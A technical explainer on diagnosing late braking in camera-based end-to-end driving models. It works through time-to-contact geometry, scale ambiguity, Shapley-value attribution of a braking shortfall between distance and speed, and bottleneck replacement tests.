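# Tracing errors in camera-based driving models to distance or speed estimates

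## How a camera-based driving model turns images into a braking command

A camera-based driving model is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake values. Engineers usually train it to imitate recorded human driving, and it often does not output the distance to an obstacle or the car's speed. When such a model brakes badly, researchers may therefore have to recover its distance and speed estimates indirectly, and test whether the braking depended on them.

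A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a delivery van stopped in its lane, 45 metres ahead. The model plans twice in a row to hold that speed, and brakes only when the van is too close for the car to stop. We can't tell from the crash alone why the model braked so late. The trained model is called the *driving policy*, its output is the *command*, and the car it drives is the *ego* car.

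### Obstacle distance, ego speed and closing speed

*Obstacle distance* is the distance along the road from the car to the object it must not hit, here 45 metres. *Ego speed* is the car's own speed, here 15 metres per second. *Closing speed* is the rate at which the obstacle distance shrinks. While the van stands still, closing speed equals ego speed, so the two are easy to confuse. If the van moves forward at 10 metres per second, closing speed drops to 5 metres per second while ego speed stays at 15.

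Obstacle distance divided by closing speed gives the *time to contact*, which is 3 seconds for the standing van and 9 seconds for the rolling one. European rules for emergency braking systems call this ratio at a given instant the "time to collision", according to EUR-Lex, the European Union's online collection of law. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines a stationary target, like the standing van, as one at a standstill in the car's lane, and a moving target, like the rolling van, as one travelling at constant speed in the same direction.

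The other vehicle's speed is a separate quantity and is harder to estimate from images. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) ask models that process images and text for three speeds: a marked vehicle's current speed, the ego car's current speed, and the speed the ego car should be going three seconds later. Evidence of the ego car's speed is spread across the whole image, since everything fixed to the ground shifts as the car moves. To estimate the marked vehicle's speed, a model has to separate that vehicle's motion from the shift caused by the ego car's own motion. The third speed is a proposed action, so it belongs with commands. Winter and colleagues warn that a plausible proposal does not establish that a model has recovered the speeds it should be based on.

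### From separate modules to one network

The older way to build a driving system is to chain separate modules. One program detects the van and puts a box around it, another predicts where the van will go, and a planner, often a set of hand-written rules, picks a path and a speed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, write that this design is easy to interpret and debug. An engineer investigating the late braking can open the log and find the distance the planner received. However, the modules have different objectives, and an error in an early module can grow as it passes through the later ones.

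An *end-to-end* policy replaces the chain with a single system that engineers train as a whole, from raw images to plan. The idea goes back to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN steered using a camera and a laser range finder. In the most common form of training, an algorithm compares the policy's plan with what the human driver did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The simplest version of this training has no term for distance or speed. The network may learn to estimate the obstacle's distance well if that helps it match human braking, but it may instead rely on a cruder cue that works nearly as well on the training recordings.

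Many end-to-end policies have extra outputs beside the plan. A common one is a *depth map*, an estimate of the distance to the visible surface at every pixel. Getting an obstacle distance from it requires identifying the pixels that belong to the van and relating them to the lane. Training a network to produce depth can improve its internal representation of the road, but Chen and colleagues found that most policies with such outputs treat them as side tasks with no explicit effect on the driving decision. The few exceptions they list use the outputs only for an additional safety check. If a model brakes late but its depth map is correct, the map therefore doesn't show whether the plan used the same information.

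A newer family, *vision-language-action models*, builds the policy around a language model that also processes images. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes versions in which one model does everything from versions in which a slow language model advises a fast conventional planner. Alpamayo-R1 (NVIDIA, 2025) is of the first kind. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates text that links a driving decision to its causes, and then generates a path of 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart. The text might name the standing van as the reason to stop while the path fails to stop short of it, and NVIDIA added a training stage partly to make the text and path consistent.

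The form of the command affects how braking appears in the data. According to Hu and colleagues, the command can be points to reach at set times, a speed profile with a curvature profile, direct values for steering, throttle and brake, or words. Alpamayo-R1 represents its path internally as a series of accelerations and curvatures, so braking appears as negative acceleration. In a list of points, braking appears only as shrinking gaps between successive points, which a separate controller has to turn into brake pressure.

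It also helps to check which component controlled the brakes. comma.ai trains an end-to-end policy that outputs both a curvature and an acceleration, but Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that the deployed version used only the policy's steering output. A classical cruise control with radar slowed the car for other vehicles. If that car had braked late for the van, the policy's acceleration output would not have explained why.

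### Policies that receive ego speed and policies that infer it

*RoG-DAgger* (2026), a paper on retraining driving policies around their mistakes, gives the general form of an end-to-end policy as a function of three inputs:

plan = Π(C, S, O)

Here O is the sensor observation, such as camera images, C is the navigation instruction, and S is the ego car's state (its position and speed). Designers disagree about S.

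Most of the recent policies mentioned here receive data on the car's own motion, including Alpamayo-R1 and the planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). The latter combines the front camera's image with four seconds of *ego history*. This history consists of 16 past states, each with position, velocity and acceleration in two directions, for 96 numbers in all. Even a planner labeled "camera-only" may receive motion data. *DriveZero* (2026) uses that label for a planner whose inputs are the current camera images, a navigation command and the car's own motion data. Because the images show just one moment, the motion data are the planner's only direct evidence of speed.

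Older designs can take in the car's motion at an unexpected point. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced this input through two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD. The official UniAD has no speed input in its planning module, but it uses the car's motion earlier, when the network builds a bird's-eye view of the scene. Without that earlier input, UniAD's plans were on average 1.03 metres from the path the human drove, measured one, two and three seconds ahead. The gap was 0.66 metres with the input and 0.46 metres when a second input was added at the planner. The basic version of the same group's BEV-Planner works without any such input.

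The comma.ai policy also receives only camera images, with no speedometer reading, and the part that chooses the action uses features from the last two seconds of video. Images can support a good estimate of the car's own speed. A separate network that Goff and colleagues trained to measure the car's motion had a mean error of 0.46 metres per second in forward speed, or about 3 per cent of the speed of the car approaching the van.

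"Speed estimation" therefore means different things depending on whether the policy receives ego speed as an input. Without that input, the policy has to estimate ego speed from the images, and the estimate can be wrong if, for instance, there are too few frames or the scene has little texture. When ego speed is supplied as a measurement, the policy still has to infer the other vehicle's speed, but the questions about ego speed are whether the supplied number was right and how much the policy relied on it. Models can rely on it heavily. When Winter and colleagues wrote a false speed into the prompt, the models' answers about current and future speed got much worse, although the video still showed the true motion.

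Some designers withhold motion information because it can mislead the network. A car waiting at a red light has a speed of zero and its brakes on for hundreds of frames, so a network can learn to brake because the speed is zero and ignore the light. Chen and colleagues call this *causal confusion* and note that many successful policies avoid part of it by using a single frame. However, the motion of other vehicles is hard to extract from a single frame, so on the approach to the van, the policy has little information to tell whether the van is standing or rolling.

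### Layers and activations

A neural network computes in *layers*. The first layers turn patches of the image into lists of numbers, and each later layer computes new lists from the earlier ones. These numbers are the network's *activations* for that input. A modular system stores the obstacle distance as a named variable, but in an end-to-end policy the distance is at best a pattern across thousands of activations. Researchers have to decode that pattern, for example with a linear probe, a simple regression fitted to the activations of the frozen network.

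*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the layout of Alpamayo 1, a model of the same NVIDIA family. Four cameras each supply their four latest images, taken at ten per second, so the oldest and newest are 0.3 seconds apart. The car in the example travels 4.5 metres in that time. The images pass through 27 blocks of layers that specialise in vision. The results then pass through 36 more blocks that process language, together with the car's past path and a text prompt. Another component, the trajectory decoder, produces the planned path by starting with random numbers and refining them step by step. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of this decoder can use what the language model's layer at the same depth computed from the images, the car's past path and the reasoning text.

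The decoder can therefore use the obstacle distance if the activations contain it. Training determines how much the decoder relies on any one source of information, and an architecture diagram doesn't show this.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test gives the policy a fixed scene and scores its single plan without carrying it out. The score is usually the plan's distance from the path a human driver took. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the plan, normally in a simulator, and the next images show the road from its new position. For the car and the van, the open-loop test scores one plan, made at 45 metres. The closed-loop test continues until the car stops or collides, so a policy that planned badly at 45 metres can still do better at 40.

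Open-loop scores are easy to compute and use real images, but they can reward a policy that hardly uses its cameras. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes, a collection of real drives that many groups use for such tests, is driving straight on. A rule that continues ahead at the current speed missed the human path by 0.83 metres on average, which beats UniAD without its speed inputs. A small network that received speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command, but no images, missed by 0.35 metres, level with the best full systems, even though it would have driven into the van.

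The policy that ranks best in open-loop tests can rank worst in closed-loop tests. Goff and colleagues compared three policies, and the one with the smallest open-loop error passed 5 of 24 closed-loop tests of settling into a lane, while the other two passed all 24. Those tests covered steering, and the group left the equivalent tests for braking to later work, so the result is more a warning about open-loop testing than a finding about late braking. Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. Their simulated images may differ from real ones in the very cues that a policy uses to estimate distance. Causes are also harder to find, because the first bad plan puts the car in the wrong place, which may lead to later errors. Researchers who want to isolate a cause tend to hold the scene fixed, and then run the closed loop to learn whether the fault persists when the policy can replan.

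### Four verdicts on the late brake

Suppose an engineer can recover what information was available to the policy when it should have started braking for the van. There are four possible findings.

**The distance was wrong.** The policy estimated that the van was 70 metres away instead of 45, and its command would have suited a van at 70 metres. The fix is to improve perception by calibrating the camera, training with measured distances, or adding more examples of vans seen from behind. This category also includes cases where the activations contain no trace of the van, because the policy then plans for an empty road.

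**The speed was wrong.** The policy may have used an ego speed of 10 metres per second instead of 15. If it infers speed from video, the remedy is more frames or better training on motion. If it receives speed as an input, an engineer should check the sensor and the signal's timing before changing the network. Alternatively, the ego speed may have been right, but the policy wrongly treated the van as rolling forward and so underestimated the closing speed. A speedometer would not have corrected that error because it measures only the car's own speed.

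**Distance and speed are both wrong.** A policy that gets all its lengths from images may underestimate them all by the same factor. If the van is 45 metres away and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the policy might estimate 30 metres and 10 metres per second. The time to contact is still correct at 3 seconds, but the braking is too weak, because stopping from 15 metres per second within 45 metres takes one and a half times the deceleration of stopping from 10 within 30. If engineers correct only the distance, the braking should become even weaker, because the policy now has 45 metres in which to stop from an estimated 10 metres per second. They have to find the common cause, such as a wrong camera height, and correct both estimates at once.

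In a **use failure**, the model has the correct distance and speed, but its braking command does not follow them. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, report such a failure in Alpamayo-1.5, whose plans followed the supplied ego history (the car's own past motion) far more closely than the obstacle. They distinguish two cases that need different fixes. In one, the part of the network that generates the path cannot produce a safe stop. In the other, it can, but the evidence of the obstacle has too little influence on it. A sharper camera or a better depth network would not help in either case. The repair has to change how the plan is made, either through training that penalises plans for ignoring the obstacle or through a constraint on the path while the network generates it.

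## What images reveal about distance and speed, and how to divide an error between them

To trace a late brake to an error in distance or speed, an engineer first has to know what the policy could have learned about each from its images. Images from one moving camera give the ratio of distance to closing speed. To get either one alone, the policy needs more information, such as the true size of an object or the camera's height above the road.

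### Scale ambiguity and time to contact

A camera maps a point at distance Z ahead and X to the side onto the image position

x = f · X / Z

where f is the camera's focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves x where it was, so a van twice as wide and twice as far away fills the same part of the picture. Motion does not settle the matter. Horn, Fang and Masaki, in *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface*, show that a point's speed across the image also depends only on ratios, and that multiplying every distance and velocity by one factor leaves it unchanged. A policy can therefore mistake 45 metres and 15 metres per second for 30 and 10, as in the earlier example. The video would look the same if every length and speed, including the camera's height, were two-thirds of its real value.

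When software estimates distances from a moving camera's images, the distances to all stationary objects share one unknown scale factor. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019) shows how software that has worked out the camera's movement up to this factor can solve for the depth of every point up to the same factor. Using a longer video does not determine the factor. The equations in *TTCDist* (2022), a paper on estimating distance with a moving camera, turn image motion into a point's position relative to where it started. Software can use them to calculate that the distance to a van has shrunk by a third, but not whether it fell from 45 metres to 30 or from 30 to 20.

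Time to contact survives the ambiguity, because the unknown factor cancels when distance is divided by speed. If the van is S metres wide and its image is s pixels wide, then s · Z = f · S. The right-hand side is constant, so s has to grow by the same percentage per second as Z shrinks. It follows that

time to contact = Z / (−dZ/dt) = s / (ds/dt)

The result doesn't depend on the focal length or the van's width. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a van two metres wide and 45 metres away has an image 44 pixels wide. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the image grows by about 15 pixels per second, and 44 divided by 15 gives the correct answer of about 3 seconds.

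Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions* credits the relation to the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who noted it in his 1957 book *The Black Cloud*. Carmakers' suppliers have since used it. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues compute time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image, which they call the natural measurements for a vision system. The relation assumes that closing speed stays constant. It gives the time until the object crosses the plane of the camera, which is how *Binary TTC* (2021) defines time to contact, so a car parked at the kerb has a time to contact even if the camera's car will not hit it. The policy still has to determine whether the object is in its path.

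Horn and colleagues point out that an object 100 pixels wide and 100 frames from contact grows by only one pixel per frame, so an accuracy of 10 per cent requires measuring its width to a tenth of a pixel. For the van, at ten images per second, the same accuracy requires measuring to about 0.15 pixels. Their method instead uses changes in brightness across a whole region of the image. On synthetic sequences made from side views of trucks, its estimates of the time to contact were up to 20 per cent too long when contact was far off and less than 10 per cent too long nearer to it. An overestimate delays braking. On video from a car in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the results looked plausible, but the group had no true values to compare them with.

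Lee (1976) argued in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* that a driver could brake using time to contact alone, without separate information about distance, speed or deceleration. The driver could use it to recognise a collision course, decide when to start braking, and adjust the braking on the way. To make that adjustment, the driver uses the rate at which time to contact changes. At constant speed, it falls by one second per second, a rate of −1. When a car at speed v and distance Z from a stationary obstacle brakes with deceleration a, the rate becomes −1 + a·Z/v². Stopping exactly at the obstacle requires a = v²/(2Z), which makes the rate −0.5. A driver who holds the rate at −0.5 or above will stop in time.

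Yilmaz and Warren (1995), in *Visual Control of Braking*, tested this on people who watched a simulated approach and worked a brake. In some trials the object stood on a checkerboard floor, which gave information about distance and speed. In others it had no background, so only its growth was visible. The average rate during braking was −0.51, and neither the floor nor the size of the object had an overall effect. These participants apparently did not need to work out a distance in metres. A trained network could brake in the same way, though this experiment does not show that any does. If so, a policy might slow down properly for the van without any distance in metres in its activations.

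Such a policy still couldn't determine from time to contact alone whether the brakes are strong enough to stop the car, or when a comfortable stop has to begin. To stop exactly at a stationary obstacle, a car must decelerate at half its speed divided by the time to contact. At 3 seconds from contact, that is 2.5 metres per second squared for a car doing 15 metres per second and 5 for a car doing 30.

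### Information that fixes the scale

**Known size.** If a van's width is known, software can calculate its distance by rearranging the relation above to Z = f · S / s. Learned systems do much the same with typical sizes. In *DECADE*, Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024) trained a small network to estimate distance from an object's type, the size and position of the box a detector draws around it, and its orientation, which a second network estimates from the cropped image. The type matters because a pedestrian and a car at the same distance have boxes of very different shapes. On KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, the mean error was 1.38 metres, or 7.3 per cent, for objects up to 150 metres away. The method depends on objects being the usual size for their type, so it will overestimate the distance to an unusually small van. Experiments that alter the image are needed to find out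 which image cues an end-to-end policy relies on.

**Camera height.** On a flat road, the point where the van's wheels touch the road appears lower in the image the closer the van is. If that point is y pixels below the horizon and the camera is H metres above the road, the van's distance is Z = f · H / y. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, names three main causes of error: a misplaced lower edge of the vehicle, a misplaced horizon, and a road that isn't flat. For a camera 1.2 metres up with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a van at 45 metres touches the road 27 pixels below the horizon. If the software puts the horizon five pixels too low, the estimate rises to about 55 metres. A tilt of less than a third of a degree can cause that error, and a car can tilt that much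 on a bump.

Stein and colleagues reduce this noise by combining height with width. The van's true width is constant, so averaging it over time makes more sense than averaging the distance, which keeps changing. Their system calculates the width in each frame from the current distance estimate, smooths it over many frames, and uses the smoothed width to get a steadier distance. This removes random errors but not the error from a wrong camera height, which distorts the width and every later distance by the same percentage.

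*Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) derives the horizon and camera height from the lane markings, so it relies less on a separate measurement of the camera's position. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) worked out how the camera's geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing speed estimates in a cruise control system. They treat these limits as a guide to what a designer has to improve.

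**A second camera.** The van appears in slightly different positions in images from two cameras a known distance apart, and the shift between the images is inversely proportional to the van's distance. The gap between the cameras provides the missing length. This method needs only one moment's images and works for moving objects too, but the cameras have to stay well aligned.

**An accelerometer.** Accelerometers measure in physical units, so in principle they can be used to distinguish a slow approach in a small scene from a fast approach in a large one. But they respond only to changes in velocity. Hailu, Gebregziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry*, prove that the information about scale in each reading is proportional to the square of the acceleration, so readings taken at constant speed in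 a straight line contain none. They also drove a small robot along three-metre paths at 0.1 metres per second. The error in scale was 9.2 per cent on a straight line, 6.4 per cent on a circle and 4.8 per cent on a figure of eight. This order fits the theory, but their index of how varied the motion was is almost the same for the line and the circle, so it doesn't explain the difference between those two.

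If a car is travelling at a steady speed on a straight road in the seconds before it should brake for the van, the accelerometer adds nothing about scale. The system has to have worked out the scale earlier, perhaps in the last bend, and kept it.

### What a speedometer settles

If the van is stationary, the car's closing speed is its speedometer reading, so a policy can calculate the distance from the images and the speedometer alone. It multiplies the time to contact, which it gets from the images, by the measured speed. For example, 3 seconds at 15 metres per second gives 45 metres.

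The same multiplication can go wrong when the vehicle may be moving. Suppose the speedometer shows 15 metres per second, the image of the vehicle is 44 pixels wide, and time to contact is 3 seconds. The vehicle could be a two-metre-wide van standing 45 metres away, or a 1.6-metre-wide car 36 metres away and rolling forward at 3 metres per second. With the car, the closing speed is 12 metres per second, and 36 divided by 12 is again 3. The two vehicles' images have the same width and grow at the same rate.

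The speedometer does fix the scale of everything that stands still, including the road. If the policy can see where another vehicle's wheels touch the road, it can estimate the distance to that point and then calculate the vehicle's speed from the time to contact. Stein and colleagues include a similar step, using the car's measured speed and the motion of points on the road surface to improve the estimate of the horizon. This approach again assumes a flat road and requires a clear view of the wheels. In dense traffic, where other vehicles hide the road surface, a policy may have to rely on typical vehicle sizes instead.

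### From distance and speed to braking

Suppose the car is now travelling faster, at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the van stands 45 metres ahead. The car should stop with a margin of 5 metres. At a constant deceleration a, a car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Setting this equal to the available distance gives the required deceleration:

a = v² / (2(d − m))

Here v is ego speed, d is obstacle distance and m is the margin. With the true values, a = 400/80 = 5.0 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. The formula ignores the delay before the brakes act and assumes that the obstacle is stationary. For a vehicle moving ahead at constant speed, closing speed replaces v.

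For small errors, the effect on the required deceleration is approximately

relative error in a ≈ 2 × (relative error in v) − (error in d) / (d − m)

A small percentage error in speed causes about twice that percentage error in the calculated braking, because the formula squares speed. The distance term has a minus sign because a longer distance calls for gentler braking. The same error in distance has a larger effect as the car gets closer, so an error of one metre changes the calculated braking by 2.5 per cent at 45 metres and by 20 per cent at 10 metres.

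In this example, the 7.3 per cent average distance error that Shahzad and colleagues report would come to 3.3 metres and change the required deceleration by about 8 per cent. The comma.ai network described earlier had a mean speed error of 0.46 metres per second, which would change it by less than 5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different data, and it leaves out errors in the other vehicle's speed. If the van were moving forward at 10 metres per second, an error of 2 metres per second in its speed would be a 20 per cent error in closing speed and would change the required deceleration by about 40 per cent.

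### Dividing a shortfall between distance and speed

Suppose the policy estimates a speed of 18 metres per second and a distance of 55 metres, and brakes exactly as the formula specifies. Its braking is 3.24 metres per second squared, which is 1.76 less than it should be. Both estimates contributed, since a lower speed and a longer distance each reduce the braking that the formula gives.

The small-error formula predicts a shortfall of 20 per cent from speed and 25 per cent from distance, 45 per cent in all. The actual shortfall is 35 per cent. Errors of this size interact, so an engineer has to calculate each case in full:

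| Speed used (m/s) | Distance used (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Outcome if the car holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 55 | 3.24 | hits the van at 10.4 m/s |
| 20 | 55 | 4.00 | hits the van at 6.3 m/s |
| 18 | 45 | 4.05 | hits the van at 6.0 m/s |
| 20 | 45 | 5.00 | stops 5 m short |

Correcting the speed first raises the deceleration from 3.24 to 4.00, an increase of 0.76. Correcting the distance then adds the remaining 1.00, so distance appears to be the larger source of error. In the opposite order, correcting the distance adds 0.81 and correcting the speed adds 0.95, so speed appears to be the larger source. Two engineers using the same estimates and formula could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this policy because they made the corrections in a different order.

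Game theory has a standard way to remove the dependence on order. Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he describes a player's share as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the braking example, the players are the two corrections, and their joint earnings are the 1.76 that they restore. Each correction's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

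speed: (0.76 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.855

distance: (1.00 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.905

Each correction adds 0.19 more when it is made second than when it is made first, because that 0.19 appears only when both corrections are in place. Averaging over the two orders assigns half of it to each correction. With three quantities to correct, such as distance, ego speed and the other vehicle's speed, there are six orders to average over.

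The rule follows from four conditions that sound reasonable for fair accounting. The shares must add up to the total. A correction that never changes the braking gets nothing, and two corrections with identical effects get equal shares. If an engineer adds two separate problems together, each correction's share of the combined problem is the sum of its shares in the two. Only Shapley's division meets all four conditions, but an engineer chooses whether to impose them, and nothing in the policy corresponds to a random order of corrections.

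The division depends on the method used and the outcome measured. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the Shapley value together with another central concept, the *core*, which contains every division that no player or group of players could improve on by themselves. In the braking example, the core allows speed any share between 0.76 and 0.95, with distance getting the rest, so either one can have the larger share. If the engineer instead measures whether the car hits the van, each gets half, because neither correction helps alone and both together prevent the crash.

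Measuring each correction as a ratio avoids the problem of order. Correcting the speed multiplies the deceleration by 1.235, and correcting the distance multiplies it by 1.25, whichever comes first. By this measure, distance accounts for slightly more of the error. This works because the formula is a product of a speed term and a distance term, but a neural network's command may not have that structure.

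The choice of quantities matters even more. Since images give time to contact directly, an engineer might reasonably describe the policy's estimates as a speed of 18 metres per second and a time to contact of 3.06 seconds, where the true values are 20 and 2.25. The policy, distance and shortfall of 1.76 are the same as before, but the Shapley shares are now 0.38 for speed and 1.38 for time to contact, so speed's share has fallen by more than half. An engineer who reports a Shapley share therefore has to say which quantities were corrected and which outcome was measured.

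All these figures also assume that the policy brakes by the formula. To learn what a real policy would do with the right speed and the wrong distance, researchers have to put those values into the running system, if its design allows that. The Shapley average can then summarise the results, but it's more useful to report all four combinations, as in the table, because they show that no single correction would have prevented the crash.

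### When distance and speed share a scale error

A policy that has no speedometer can make the shared scale error described earlier. If it uses a camera height of 1.35 metres when the true height is 1.5, it estimates the speed as 18 metres per second and the distance as 40.5 metres, both 90 per cent of the true values. The formula then gives a deceleration of 4.56 metres per second squared, which is 0.44 too weak.

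Correcting only the distance lowers the deceleration to 4.05, and correcting only the speed raises it to 5.63, which is more than necessary. The Shapley shares are 1.01 for speed and −0.57 for distance. They add up to the shortfall, but they misleadingly suggest that the distance estimate helped, when it was wrong for the same reason as the speed estimate.

If the engineer describes the same fault using speed and time to contact, time to contact is correct and speed accounts for the entire shortfall. If the engineer uses distance and time to contact instead, distance accounts for all of it. So there is no single answer here to whether the shortfall comes from distance or speed. Correcting the camera height restores the full 5.0.

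Comparing the ratios of estimated to true values can reveal such a fault. Here the ratio is 0.9 for both speed and distance. Lane widths and distances to parked cars should show the same ratio in every scene. If a speedometer supplied the speed, the ratio for speed would be 1, and the wrong camera height would cause an error only in distance. In the earlier example, the ratios were 0.9 for speed and 1.22 for distance, so no single scale correction could have fixed both.

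## Models that output distance and speed, and tests that replace those outputs with true values

Some driving policies output the distance to the vehicle ahead as a number, and a separate controller turns that number into throttle and brake values. When such a policy brakes late, an engineer can replace its estimate with the true distance, run the controller again and see whether the braking improves. The result is informative only if that number is the controller's sole source of distance information.

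### Policies that drive from a short list of numbers

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network to reduce each camera image to 13 numbers. These are the car's angle to the road, the distances to nearby lane markings, and the distances to the cars ahead in its own lane and the lanes beside it. The training images, nearly 485,000 of them, came from a racing game that a person played for 12 hours. A hand-written controller receives the 13 numbers and the car's speed, which the game supplies. When it has to slow down for a car ahead, it sets a target speed:

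target speed = v_max · (1 − exp(−c · distance / v_max − d))

Here v_max is the highest speed allowed, and c and d are constants that the designer calibrates. The target speed falls as the car gets closer to the one ahead, and the controller accelerates or brakes to reach it.

This formula doesn't include closing speed, so at 45 metres it gives the same target speed for a stationary van as for one moving forward at 10 metres per second. The policy doesn't estimate the other vehicle's speed, so it can't make errors in that estimate, but it also can't start braking earlier for the stationary van.

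In the game, the network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead in its lane was off by an average of 4.7 metres for cars between 2 and 50 metres away. Chen and colleagues found the estimates reliable up to about 30 metres, beyond which a car was a tiny spot in their small images. They considered this sufficient because their car never exceeded 72 km/h, and it drove without collisions. However, the cars it had to avoid were in moving traffic. To stop from 72 km/h for a stationary van first seen at 30 metres, with 5 metres to spare, a car would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared, near the limit for an ordinary car.

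For comparison, the group also trained a network to predict steering directly from images, and in traffic it often hit the car ahead. It had only about 80,000 training images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the intermediate distances helped.

*Beyond Grand Theft Auto V for Training, Testing and Enhancing Deep Learning* (Martinez, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up that used images from another video game, cut the list to eight numbers. Errors were much larger for distances to cars than for distances to lane markings. The worst errors for the car directly ahead often arose when distant cars in the neighbouring lanes were hard to tell apart from it. When an obstacle distance is wrong, the network may therefore have given a good estimate for a different car, and an engineer should check for that before concluding that the network misjudges scale.

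Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018), in *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, extended the approach to town streets in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their network uses video from one front camera and outputs six values. Three are continuous: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance to the centre of the lane and the angle to the road. The other three indicate a red light, a speed sign and an obstacle immediately ahead. A hand-written controller follows other vehicles using a target-speed formula similar to DeepDriving's, again with the car's measured speed. If the network's probability for an obstacle immediately ahead is above 0.7, the controller cuts the throttle and brakes fully.

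This emergency stop covers only the first 8.2 metres in front of the car's front axle. A car at 15 metres per second needs 14 metres to stop under full braking of 8 metres per second squared, so it would still hit the standing van. The car therefore has to start slowing well before then, based on the distance estimate. This was hardly a problem in the benchmark, because the group limited the car to 20 km/h, from which it could stop in about two metres. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, their policy drove 1.68 km on average between collisions with other cars, compared with 0.47 km for a modular system and 0.44 km for a network that imitated human driving directly.

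Sauer and colleagues also traced one fault, the car occasionally drifting off the street, to a single wrong output: the estimated distance to the lane centre. In one weather condition, tree shadows on the road disturbed this estimate. The steering formula uses the estimate, so an error in it directly affects steering. A rerun with the true distance could confirm that nothing else was at fault.

### Strict bottlenecks and side outputs

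Both policies have a *strict bottleneck*, which means that everything the controller learns from the images has to pass through the list of output values. In machine learning, the general name for this design is a *concept bottleneck model*. *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of such models, defines it as two stages. One network maps the raw input to concepts that people can interpret, and a second computes the final output solely from those concepts. With x for the images and c for the list of values:

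strict bottleneck: c = g(x), command = f(c)

Many other policies compute the same kind of values as a *side output*. The images first produce shared activations h, and the values and the command both come from these:

side output: h = e(x), c = g(h), command = f(h)

Overwriting the distance in a side output doesn't change the command. The policy may still use distance, because f may get the same information from h. Most of the depth maps described earlier are side outputs. In a mixed design, the command depends on both c and h. If replacing the distance in c changes the command only slightly, the policy may rely little on distance, or it may get the distance from h. To find out which, researchers have to change the activations too.

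The car's measured speed usually reaches the controller without passing through the bottleneck, as in both policies above. The test still works because an engineer can log and replace that number like any other.

Several recent driving systems have a bottleneck that contains descriptions of the scene instead of distances and speeds. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, which scores possible paths using only named situations such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". Motional, the self-driving company that developed CW-Net with MIT, lists the work as a 2026 paper in *Nature*. If such a system braked late for the van and that situation was inactive, an engineer could switch it on and see whether a braking path then scored highest. This could show whether the system failed to recognise the situation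 or failed to act on it, but not whether the error was in distance or speed, since neither passes through the bottleneck as a number. CW-Net also starts from a list of objects rather than from images, so an earlier system may already have made the error.

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) predicts both the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead from several hundred scene concepts written by people or a language model. Distance is a final output alongside steering, so replacing it with the true value can't change the steering.

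In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a model that processes images and text answers yes-or-no questions about the scene. A program then uses the answers to check proposed actions against the UK Highway Code, and the results guide training. The program gets the vehicle's speed and following distance from the vehicle's state data, so an error in either number would not come from the model.

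*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a distance calculation after an end-to-end policy. Most of its rules convert a measured distance into the highest speed from which the car can still stop, using v² = 2 · a · d, and brake the car if it exceeds that speed. With 40 metres available and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second. If the system mistakenly measures 50 metres, the limit rises to 22.4, and a car travelling at 20 gets no extra braking. This error does no harm if the end-to-end policy is already braking hard enough, so an engineer has to check whether the limit was active when the car braked late.

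*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts its concepts from the activations of an already trained policy, so changing those concepts means intervening on the activations. The policy has no bottleneck of the kind described here.

### The replacement test

Given a strict bottleneck, an engineer can test a late brake in four steps.

1. **Log the run.** At every time step, record the policy's estimates, reference measurements of distance and speed, and the command. The references come from the simulator or, on a real road, from laser or radar sensors. The estimated and reference distances must have the same end points. Sauer and colleagues measured between the nearest points of the two cars' bounding boxes, while for real images Chen and colleagues measured from the centre of the car with the camera. Confusing the two would add an apparent error of about two metres.
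2. **Reproduce the fault.** Feed the logged estimates back into the controller. If the command differs from the logged one, the controller depends on something missing from the log, such as a value it remembers from earlier.
3. **Replace the estimates in a fixed scene.** Run the controller with the true distance and the estimated speed, then with the estimated distance and the true speed, then with both true values. Compare each command with the original.
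4. **Repeat the runs in closed loop.** Let the car follow each new command, and recalculate the true values from its new position at every step.

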